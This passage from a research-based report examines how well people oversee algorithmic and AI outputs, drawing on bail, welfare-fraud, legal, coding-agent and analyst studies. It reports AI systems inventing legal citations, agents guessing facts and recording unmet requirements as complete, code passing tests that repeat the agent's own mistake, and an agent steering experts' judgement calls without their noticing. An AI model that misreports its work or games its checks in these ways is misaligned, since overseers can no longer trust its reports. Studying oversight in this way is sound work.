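| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
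| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be reversed as those the computer made alone. The agency did not choose at random which cases to refer, so this difference does not show that investigators caught half of the computer's errors. The referred cases may have had stronger evidence or more complete records from the start. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* described a fault in importing data that often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed. If this fault affected the computer-only cases more, they would have had more errors even if the investigators' reviews made no difference.

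The review also covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out anyone whom an investigator had cleared. We therefore can't tell from the published figures what share of the wrongful accusations investigators caught. If 85% of the referred accusations were wrong and investigators never cleared a guilty person, they would have had to clear 86% of the wrongly accused people for 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong. If only 44% of the referred accusations were wrong, investigators might have caught none of the errors.

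Investigators could not have corrected some of the errors without breaking the agency's own rules. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, at an earlier stage of the review, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings that involved staff. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and used the result as evidence that they were working while on benefits, much as Robodebt averaged annual earnings. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The other reversals made up about 13% of the findings reviewed.

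A reversal did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. The agency says that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do, so some people who had committed fraud may have had their penalties cancelled. The 85% is the share of fraud findings the state could not defend, which is a serious failure even if some of the accusations were true.

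### What an override rate can show

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one. In Allegheny County, staff dropped 34% of the reports that the software flagged for investigation. In Anwar and colleagues' study, 15% of judges followed fewer than 40% of the recommendations to release people, while 22% followed more than 70%.

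These rates don't measure whether the overrides improved decisions. The best and worst judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had similar override rates, so a court could hardly have used the rate to identify its most careful judges. An overall rate can also hide large differences between types of recommendation. The city's overall rate was 18%, but judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain people.

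An override rate can barely change while decisions change substantially. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examined a tool for deciding whether to detain immigrants in the United States. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention much more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation, and supervisors reversed more of the officers' decisions to release people.

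Suppose officers follow every recommendation to release and override 10% of recommendations to detain. If the tool recommends release for 50 of 100 people, officers will release 55 in total. If it then recommends detention for all 100, they will release 10. The override rate for detention is 10% in both cases, so a manager who watched only that rate would not notice that 45 more people were detained.

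Override rates are more useful for deciding what to investigate. If two judges receive similar defendants and one overrides the algorithm three times as often, the court should find out why. An organisation also has reason to investigate when overrides fall suddenly after a new target or approval rule, as in the earlier example of the supervisor's signature.

### When it is reasonable to require staff to follow the machine

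Requiring staff to follow the software reduces errors in yes-or-no decisions whenever most overrides are wrong, as the earlier arithmetic shows. The evidence from bail and hiring suggests that this happens often enough for organisations to consider such a rule, but three conditions should hold first.

Before an organisation requires staff to follow every recommendation, it should measure the software's accuracy in actual use. Testing before launch would not have revealed the fault in Allegheny County's software, which arose when it retrieved live data. Staff who must follow every recommendation cannot limit the harm from a fault like this, so someone should keep independently checking a random sample of cases for as long as the rule is in force.

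For a strict rule against overrides to make sense, staff should also have no relevant knowledge that the software lacks. Checking whether their past overrides improved outcomes is a better test of this than asking them, because the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm may well have believed that they knew better. Even where most staff fail this test, a strict rule would also block overrides by the few who pass. Judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half, so a court could in principle give more discretion to those with a good record. But Angelova and colleagues found the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to identify most of these judges reliably, and this would be even harder in an office whose staff handle fewer cases. Giving the software the missing information, where possible, may be more practical than ranking the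 staff.

Finally, people affected by a wrong decision need an appeal that works in practice. Michigan allowed appeals, but they resolved only about 7% of the fraud findings from the period (4,955 of 67,739), and the state later reversed most of the rest. As with Medicare patients, most errors stay in place when few people use their right to appeal. The reviewer also has to examine the facts afresh, because an official who repeated Michigan's wage averaging would have reached the same wrong answer.

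Hotel pricing could nearly meet all three conditions. A hotel can measure its revenue and limit how far the software may move a price, and a guest who dislikes the price can book elsewhere. The invented child-protection office meets none of them. It does not follow up the files it closes, and its caseworkers can read a nurse's note that contradicts the score. An appeal would not help, because a family whose file is closed without a visit may never learn that anyone reported them, and a young child could hardly appeal alone.

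## What happens to review when AI produces finished work?

The systems in the earlier cases mostly gave reviewers a score, a date or a yes-or-no recommendation. Many organisations now use AI to write the whole report, brief or computer program. Suppose the child-protection office replaces its risk score with a system that reads each referral, searches the family's records and writes a three-page assessment. In one case the assessment advises against a visit, and the caseworker has to read and sign it.

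A caseworker who doubted the score of 3 knew what to dispute. But an assessment written by AI might make forty statements, and the most damaging error could be the statement that the family has no recorded health concerns, which the system wrote because its search never reached the health service's database. Nothing on the page looks wrong, so the caseworker has to notice that a nurse's note is missing from a clear, well-organised text.

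Disagreeing also takes more work. Rejecting a score may need only a click and a reason, but correcting a report means rewriting part of it and checking that the rest still follows. In the simplified model of overriding, this extra work raises the effort *k*, so the reviewer must be surer that something is wrong before acting. A reviewer can also feel that they have reviewed a report after only fixing a few clumsy sentences.

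Polished output may discourage checking. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed nearly 10,000 conversations and found that users were less likely to check for errors when the output looked polished. People who kept refining an answer questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often as those who didn't, though more careful people may do more of both.

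### A lawyer who checked only the style

Review failed in *Mata v. Avianca*, an early and well-documented case in which a passenger sued an airline. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched a filing with ChatGPT and cited court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz could not practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order of 22 June 2023, LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases.

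Avianca's lawyers then told the court they could not find several of the decisions. When Judge Castel demanded copies, LoDuca and Schwartz submitted text that ChatGPT had made up. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

LoDuca's signature was supposed to serve the same purpose as a supervisor's, although he was not Schwartz's boss. He relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, rather than on a machine, so if anyone showed automation bias, it was Schwartz. The person who signs AI-generated work often receives it under a trusted colleague's name, and a warning about trusting AI won't help someone who thinks they are trusting a person.

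This error was also easy to catch, because anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a case exists. Most statements in a report can't be checked this way.

### More output than anyone can read

Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes in a working day and 200 outputs to approve, or 2.4 minutes for each. If a real check takes 12 minutes, the reviewer can check 40 outputs and can only sign the other 160 without checking them.

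If 20 of the 200 outputs are wrong and the reviewer picks which ones to check at random, the 40 will contain about four of the errors. The catch rate therefore can't exceed 20% on average, however good the reviewer is. If a check finds only half of the errors in front of it, the catch rate falls to 10%. In general, while there is too much to check, it is

*c* = *h* × *T* / (*n* × *t*)

where *h* is the share of errors that a check finds, *T* is the time available, *n* is the number of outputs and *t* is the time one check takes. If the system produces twice as much, the catch rate halves, even though neither the system nor the reviewer has got any worse.

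Checking all 200 outputs would take 2,400 minutes, or five working days. That could still be worthwhile. If a person needs an hour to write each output, writing them all would take 25 days, so using AI with full review would save 20. A manager who allows only one day for review would save 24, but the extra four days come entirely from signing 160 outputs unchecked.

A reviewer who can guess which outputs are wrong will do better than 20%. But the reviewer would need signs of error that are visible in much less than 12 minutes, and fluent text has few.

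Review is harder when the work comes from an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, an agent will complete a 20-step task without a mistake about 82% of the time, and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Some mistakes are harmless, and agents correct some of their own, but a wrong assumption at an early step can affect everything that follows and still produce a final answer that looks consistent.

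### What people miss when they check an agent

Researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research ran three small studies of this kind of checking, described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots.

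In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

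These mistakes are very different from a wrong score, because the arithmetic could be flawless. The agent's display contained the information needed to spot the guess, but participants found it long and repetitive.

The second study tested shorter summaries. People caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so some of the gap may reflect their difficulty. Still, the participants' explanations fit the ranking, since those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when the agent makes a mistake carrying it out.

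The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report:

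| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful gain. The increase came entirely from fewer false overrides. People caught 54% of the errors with either display, but those who missed an error were noticeably more confident with the new one.

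The green ticks may explain why, because the researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account of its work. A requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. A designer could hardly avoid this without an independent way to check the agent.

With only 12 participants, the study can't measure any of these differences precisely. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which probably evened out accuracy between the displays, and several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. Office staff using such an interface might therefore feel more certain yet catch fewer errors than these participants did.

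### Shortcuts among software developers

Software developers have more experience of supervising agents than almost anyone. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the technology company where the researchers worked.

Much of the developers' oversight took place before the agent started. They set limits on what it could do, such as a list of things it must never delete, and they drafted plans with it and broke large jobs into small ones. Few watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the code, and here they described four shortcuts:

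- treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did
- treating code that passes its tests as correct
- skimming the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd
- trusting the agent when the subject was unfamiliar

All four shortcuts save a lot of time, but each can fail in a predictable way. An agent can depart from its plan. If it misunderstood the request and also wrote the tests, the code may pass because the tests repeat the mistake. A reviewer who skims notices what looks wrong but misses what was left out. The last shortcut is the most worrying, because it removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least able to notice a problem. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

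Another gave the same job to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. That is reasonable if the agents err independently, but two models trained on similar material may well make the same mistake.

Corrections also take reviewers' time. Several developers said that when they asked an agent to fix one thing, they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. If a check takes 12 minutes and each output needs two rounds of corrections, the reviewer spends 36 minutes per output and can finish 13 in a 480-minute day instead of 40.

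Not all the developers cut corners. One whose code fed into a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others let agents work freely on prototypes, where mistakes do little harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and the capacity arithmetic supports that view. The interviews date from July and August 2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now often complete jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so skipping live monitoring is probably riskier than it was then.

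### Choices that experts think they made themselves

Some decisions in finished work have no right answer. Two competent analysts may choose different ways to measure something, or different statistical methods. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. The guessed youth price at the aquarium was a decision about how to do the work.

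Anthropic also tested whether experts keep control of the choices that matter, in a randomised trial described in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Fifty professional analysts used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to evaluate a programme from data and recommend whether to continue it. On four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The analysts did not know about the coin flip.

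On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was weaker, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.069). Yet Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the options the agent had favoured earlier were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A supervisor who questioned only the final recommendation would therefore miss the earlier decisions, where the agent had more influence.

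More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. So asking the person who signed a report how they reached its conclusion may not reveal how much of it came from the AI.

Neither option was wrong, so the trial measured deference rather than failure to catch errors. Deferring may even have been sensible. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation would be foolish to give up these gains so that its analysts could choose their own statistical methods.

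The harder problem arises when many people use the same agent. Suppose ten analysts would split evenly between two methods without the agent. If they all use an agent that favours the first method, and follow it as often as the analysts in the trial did, about nine will choose that method. Their manager will see what looks like a consensus of independent experts, although most of the agreement comes from one model.

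### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over time because using agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

The argument extends Bainbridge's point that automation takes away the practice its overseer needs. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving its actions, following its plan and anticipating harm. When approval requests keep coming, people stop reading them and lose track of what the agent is doing.

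Mitchell and colleagues add a step that Bainbridge could not have foreseen. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, including whether users seem to approve of an output. A tired overseer approves a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as success, training will produce more such summaries, which make the next overseer even less attentive.

Mitchell and colleagues' best-supported claim is that people review agents' work superficially. Their evidence comes partly from the interviews with developers, and Passi is an author of both that study and their own paper, but the Microsoft Research experiments also support the claim. None of this shows that people have become less able to review work carefully. The interviews recorded what developers did at one point in time, and a developer who skims may be as capable of careful review as ever.

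As evidence for loss of ability, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss, users' own accounts, and a study of people writing essays. The medical findings on skill loss already conflict. In the essay study, writers who used a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. This is an early result from a writing task, so it does not test how people check an agent's work, and less brain activity during an easier task is not the same as a lasting loss of skill. The feedback loop through training is plausible, since people are known to prefer models that flatter them, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not document a system that went through the whole cycle.

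The remedy for poor review depends on whether reviewers' ability or effort has declined. Staff who have the skill but lack the time would review better as soon as their manager gave them fewer outputs to check, but those who have lost the skill, or never had it, would first need practice doing the work themselves.

Expertise seems to help. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less, so they would look like weaker employees in an office that measures completed work.

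Some suggest that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. That difference makes adapting harder but doesn't rule it out. They also reject the claim that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that flexible systems will always fail sometimes. That seems right, but the earlier arithmetic shows that a review can add more errors than it removes once a system is accurate enough. Their case is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records or sending money, where catching one rare error may be worth many needless interruptions.

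### When employers count AI use

Many employers worry that staff don't use AI enough, while researchers worry about overreliance. One such employer is UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth had tied case managers' targets to a forecast. According to Becker's *UnitedHealth tracks AI use among some staff*, sources told Bloomberg that the company checks whether some employees in its Optum division use tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a day. A training document describes a dashboard that flags "adoption gaps".

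This pressure is much weaker than naviHealth's target. The dashboard, as described, counts employees' use of the AI, not their agreement with it, so an employee can ask one question a day and ignore the answer.

The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved, Stoller (2026) reported in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. That may be wise, since skipping review of the AI's work is one of the easiest ways to save time. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported that incentives were changing as the costs of the tools became apparent.

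The best evidence on the effects of AI usage targets comes from a medical-device company in China. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after the company ordered about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Only 14.8% had ever tried the assistant before the order. The company warned employees the first time they missed the target and fined those who repeatedly missed it about 2% of average monthly pay.

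The order got many people to try the assistant, but much of the use was for show. Among those who used it, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity surged towards the end of each month. The researchers could read every query and found that 31% were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

The company later lowered the target to 100. Its branches adopted the change at different times, so the researchers could compare branches under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut the average number of queries by 30%. A drop in repeated and off-task queries accounted for about 90% of that fall, while the number of useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff, the only group whose individual performance the researchers could observe.

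Gong and colleagues did not measure whether employees checked the assistant's answers, and neither the reports on UnitedHealth and Mimecast nor the studies of agents tested how a use target affects checking. The effects are probably mixed. Someone who repeats a question to reach 200 doesn't intend to use the answer, so it doesn't need checking. But these queries take time that could be spent checking other answers. If each of 62 pointless queries (31% of 200) takes a minute, the employee loses about an hour a month, enough for five 12-minute checks.

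Genuine use is the greater concern, because a target that makes people produce more work with AI increases *n* in the capacity formula, and the catch rate falls unless managers also provide more time for review. Targets for AI use may also change what employees want to be seen doing. The freelancers in Almog's study accepted the AI's answers less often when an evaluator could see them change their answers, because they feared looking unsure of themselves. Where a manager praises AI use, the same concern for reputation might make people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong.

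An employer can't tell from a dashboard of queries whether employees check the AI's answers, because someone who verifies every answer and someone who pastes each one straight into a report may leave identical logs.

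## Which changes help reviewers catch more errors?

Researchers have mostly tested ways to make individual reviewers check more carefully. Some recent studies examine which cases people should review at all. Researchers have hardly tested changes in management, such as protecting staff who override the software, so the case for those changes rests mainly on reasoning about why reviewers fail to correct errors.

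### Making people answerable for accuracy

Organisations might help reviewers catch more errors by making them clearly responsible for accuracy. Students in the 1999 flight simulation made more errors when they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility. *Check the box!* (2023) summarises a 2000 study by Skitka's group, in which making people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

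Other results on accountability are mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held professional pilots accountable in simulated flights and found no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless did check the automation more, but conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable.

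*Check the box!* also describes a new experiment, in which people used a dashboard to shortlist job applicants. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that there were 93 participants. Some read general information about the system, some read that it could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check more and to rate their own decisions more highly, while the reminder of responsibility did neither. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, so the warning probably improved choices, but this is weaker evidence than a direct effect of the warning on choices would be.

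Telling reviewers that they are responsible may do little if nobody will check the result. What they are accountable for also matters. NaviHealth's case managers were highly accountable, but for the number of days of care. If an office investigates only mistakes that follow an override, more accountability raises the blame threshold and makes staff defer more. For accountability to have the intended effect, the office must also investigate wrong recommendations that staff accepted, which means finding out what happened in those cases.

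Letting reviewers experience the system's failures may work better than giving them a written warning. *Check the box!* cites process-control experiments in which people who encountered the system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. Less reliance isn't always an improvement, because people who distrust a system in general will also reject more of its correct answers.

### Adding a second person

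Adding a second reviewer seems likely to catch more errors. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates that if one inspector finds 70% of faults, two who work completely independently should find 91% between them (1 − 0.3²).

People who check something together rarely work independently. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared students who flew a flight simulator alone with students who flew it in pairs (48 individuals and 48 pairs, according to Skitka's report to NASA). Both members of a pair had to watch the instruments, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties. Neither the second person nor adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen made a significant difference to errors of omission or commission.

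In two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system either alone or with a partner. When partners expected only the team's performance to be evaluated, they did fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair together did no better than one person. Psychologists call this reduced effort *social loafing*. It disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance, and pairs then did better than one person.

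Seeing the first reviewer's answer also affects how the second one works. Cymek asked people to search images for rare targets, as radiologists do in breast-cancer screening. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, there was no sign of loafing, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching than the first and raised fewer false alarms, and the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

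A supervisor who countersigns a caseworker's decision is in the same position as an inspector who can see the marks, as LoDuca was when he signed Schwartz's filing. An office that wants a second opinion should hide the first answer from the second reviewer. It should probably hide the software's score as well, because two people who have seen the same wrong number may both give answers close to it. The advice about the score is an inference, since Cymek's participants had no AI recommendation.

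### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Because of anchoring, it may help to hide the score until the caseworker has entered a judgement. Researchers call measures like this *cognitive forcing*. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that these measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. However, three such measures failed in a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They did least for participants who scored low on a scale of how much they enjoy thinking hard.

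Rosbach's study of pathologists gives another reason for caution. The AI's number swayed them even though they had given their own estimates first, but two weeks had passed, so many had probably forgotten those estimates. An office that tries this should show reviewers their first answer next to the AI's score, and keep that answer out of appraisals for the reason suggested by Almog's study of freelancers.

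Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's may make them too reluctant to change it. Berger and colleagues found that people already reject most good advice that conflicts with their first answer. Making a first judgement also takes as long as doing the work without the software, which removes much of the reason for buying it. The practice makes most sense for decisions where a missed error would have serious consequences.

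Another option is to show only the evidence for and against each possible answer, without a recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared this design with one that recommended an answer. People were no better at telling right from wrong with one design than with the other, but the recommendation made them more likely to say yes. Experts shifted as much as novices. An office that compared the designs only on overall accuracy would see no difference, although one could be producing more false alarms and the other more missed cases.

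### What explanations do when the AI is wrong

Many organisations expect explanations to help reviewers spot mistakes. Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested this in *AI Transparency Paradox* with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 real cases and estimated the probability of different diagnoses before and after seeing advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Some students saw only the advice, and others also saw the reasons for it.

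Explanations made the AI's advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. They raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and cut it by 4.6 when it was wrong. Judging by how far the students changed their estimates, they treated explained advice as if its source were 88% accurate when the advice was right and 79% accurate when the advice was wrong. Students who had been least sure of the diagnosis gained 13.8 points from explained advice when it was right and lost 14.4 when it was wrong.

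Explanations still helped on average because the AI was usually right. Weighted by how often each occurred, the two effects give a gain of about 1.9 points (0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6). The paper reports a net gain of 3.2, but that figure leaves out the harm in cases where the AI was wrong. With effects of this size, explanations of this kind raise overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. They do so by lowering the false-override rate, but they also lower the catch rate, so an organisation that keeps human reviewers to catch errors would be making them worse at that job.

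Explanations can also make checking quicker. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. The assistant for court files fits this pattern, because it quoted a passage that the law students could open and read. A plausible paragraph about why a family is low-risk gives a caseworker no source to open unless it links to the nurse's note.

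Khanna and colleagues calculate that showing explanations selectively, for example only when the AI's confidence passes a threshold, would be worth 25–40% more than always showing them. They did not test such a rule on people, and it would backfire with a system that is often confident when wrong.

### Choosing which cases people should review

If reviewers improve some decisions and worsen others, an organisation could send them only the cases where they help. Those cases are hard to predict because people change how they work when they see advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) presents a method for predicting them. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology study.

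The method is for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. It requires an AI that gives a *calibrated* probability, *x*, so that, for example, 70% of the statements it rates 70% likely to be true are true. The researchers show people statements along with the AI's probability and record *V*(*x*), the share of answers that are correct at each value of *x*. *V*(*x*) already includes the effects of misplaced trust, laziness and whatever people know that the AI doesn't, so the researchers don't have to measure those separately.

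If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above one half and "false" otherwise, so it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The organisation should therefore let the AI decide wherever

*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and send the other cases to people.

Suppose the AI gives a probability of 95% for 600 statements and 60% for another 400. People who see these probabilities are right on 88% of the first group and 75% of the second. The AI alone would get 810 right (570 + 240), and people who reviewed everything would get 828 (528 + 300). If the AI decided the first 600 and people decided the rest, they would get 870 right (570 + 300).

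The organisation then has to choose how much to tell people about the cases they receive. A vaguer message might make them work harder. Researchers can test this by comparing, for example, the average of *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6) with *V*(0.5), which is how accurate people would be if both kinds of case carried the same message of "50%". In the fact-checking experiment used to test the method, people were more accurate when given precise numbers, so the best policy was to show them the AI's exact probability.

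The participants worked online, had a financial incentive to be right, and received predictions from GPT-4o. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information. They also gave too much weight to their own judgement, so people who saw a confident prediction were right less often than they would have been by copying it. The radiologists had also underused the AI, but because they gave too little weight to its evidence.

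The researchers used these results to predict how five policies would perform, and then tested the policies in a second experiment:

| Cases where the AI is confident | Other cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | People decide and see its probability | Most accurate |
| AI decides | People decide without AI | No clear difference from the most accurate |
| People decide and see its probability | The same | Best if people must decide everything |
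| People decide and see one of three levels | The same | No clear difference from seeing the exact probability |
| People decide without AI | The same | Clearly worse than with AI |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, and showing people the AI's prediction for the cases they kept added almost nothing. An organisation worried about automation bias could therefore withhold those predictions and keep most of the benefit, because reviewers can't defer to a recommendation they never see.

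The method assumes that people respond to "70%" in the same way whatever other cases they see. That held well enough in a short experiment, but it might not hold for caseworkers who receive only difficult files for a year or forget what an ordinary file looks like. The AI's probabilities also have to stay calibrated. A fault like Allegheny County's could make a system produce wrong predictions with high confidence for files that no person will open. To estimate *V*(*x*), an office also needs to know the right answers, and the invented child-protection office does not know them.

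People add less when the AI is better. The researchers used the same *V*(*x*) to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. In fact-checking, the AI can find most of the information a person can, so the estimate is little evidence about work where staff have information that the software lacks.

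### Advice for people who won't always follow it

An organisation can also change what the AI system recommends. Designers usually calculate the best action assuming that staff will carry it out. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2026) shows mathematically that when staff follow advice only some of the time, recommending a different action may lead to better results.

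Suppose the software can advise a caseworker either to visit a family now or to close the file and phone the school in a week. On a scale from 0 to 100, a visit scores 75. Closing the file scores 100 if the caseworker makes the call and 20 if the caseworker forgets. If caseworkers always call, closing the file is the better plan. If they make only half of the calls, closing the file scores 60 on average, and the software should advise a visit. Closing the file is the better advice only if they make more than about 69% of the calls.

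Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method guarantees an improvement on the organisation's existing practice, within the assumptions of their model. It limits the damage when people depart from advice but does not help them notice that the advice is wrong. It could even make wrong advice harder to notice, because a caseworker who knows that the software adjusts its advice to allow for forgetful colleagues can no longer read "visit" as a sign that the family is at high risk.

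### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

To tell whether any of these remedies works, a manager has to know what share of errors reviewers catch. The manager can measure this by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. Airports have done this for years with *threat image projection* systems, which add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags, then notify the screener that the threat was fictional. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

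Screeners at one European airport found 88% of the threats planted in their X-ray images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). But when 51 screeners examined a sample of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way. Some threats appeared to pass through another object, and some lay where no attacker would hide them. If screeners recognise planted threats because they look odd, they would find a smaller share of real ones.

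Planted errors may also make people better at finding real ones. People often miss targets that rarely occur. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, when only one display in ten contained a T. Adding extra displays with a known T, and telling students afterwards where it was, helped them find more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that students searched better because targets seemed more common, and that the benefit was largely confined to targets resembling the planted ones. An office that plants only wrong dates of birth therefore probably won't make its caseworkers better at noticing a missing nurse's note.

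Realistic test errors are hard to create. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a researcher put 100 errors into scientific papers to test AI reviewers. The errors in the first set were so basic that the AI models found them straight away. More realistic errors required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. Omissions like these are also the errors that matter most in AI-written reports.

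An office needs many planted errors to estimate its catch rate precisely. If caseworkers catch 20 out of 50, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. If one caseworker catches 4 out of 10, the interval runs from 12% to 74%, so the test is useful for judging an office but a poor basis for appraising one person. The test also needs correct outputs, because a caseworker who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Someone must keep a list of the planted cases and withdraw them before they affect a real family.

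The evidence from airports and letter searches comes from people looking at images. Any claim that planting errors also improves the review of risk scores or written reports is still an inference.

### Blind review of a random sample

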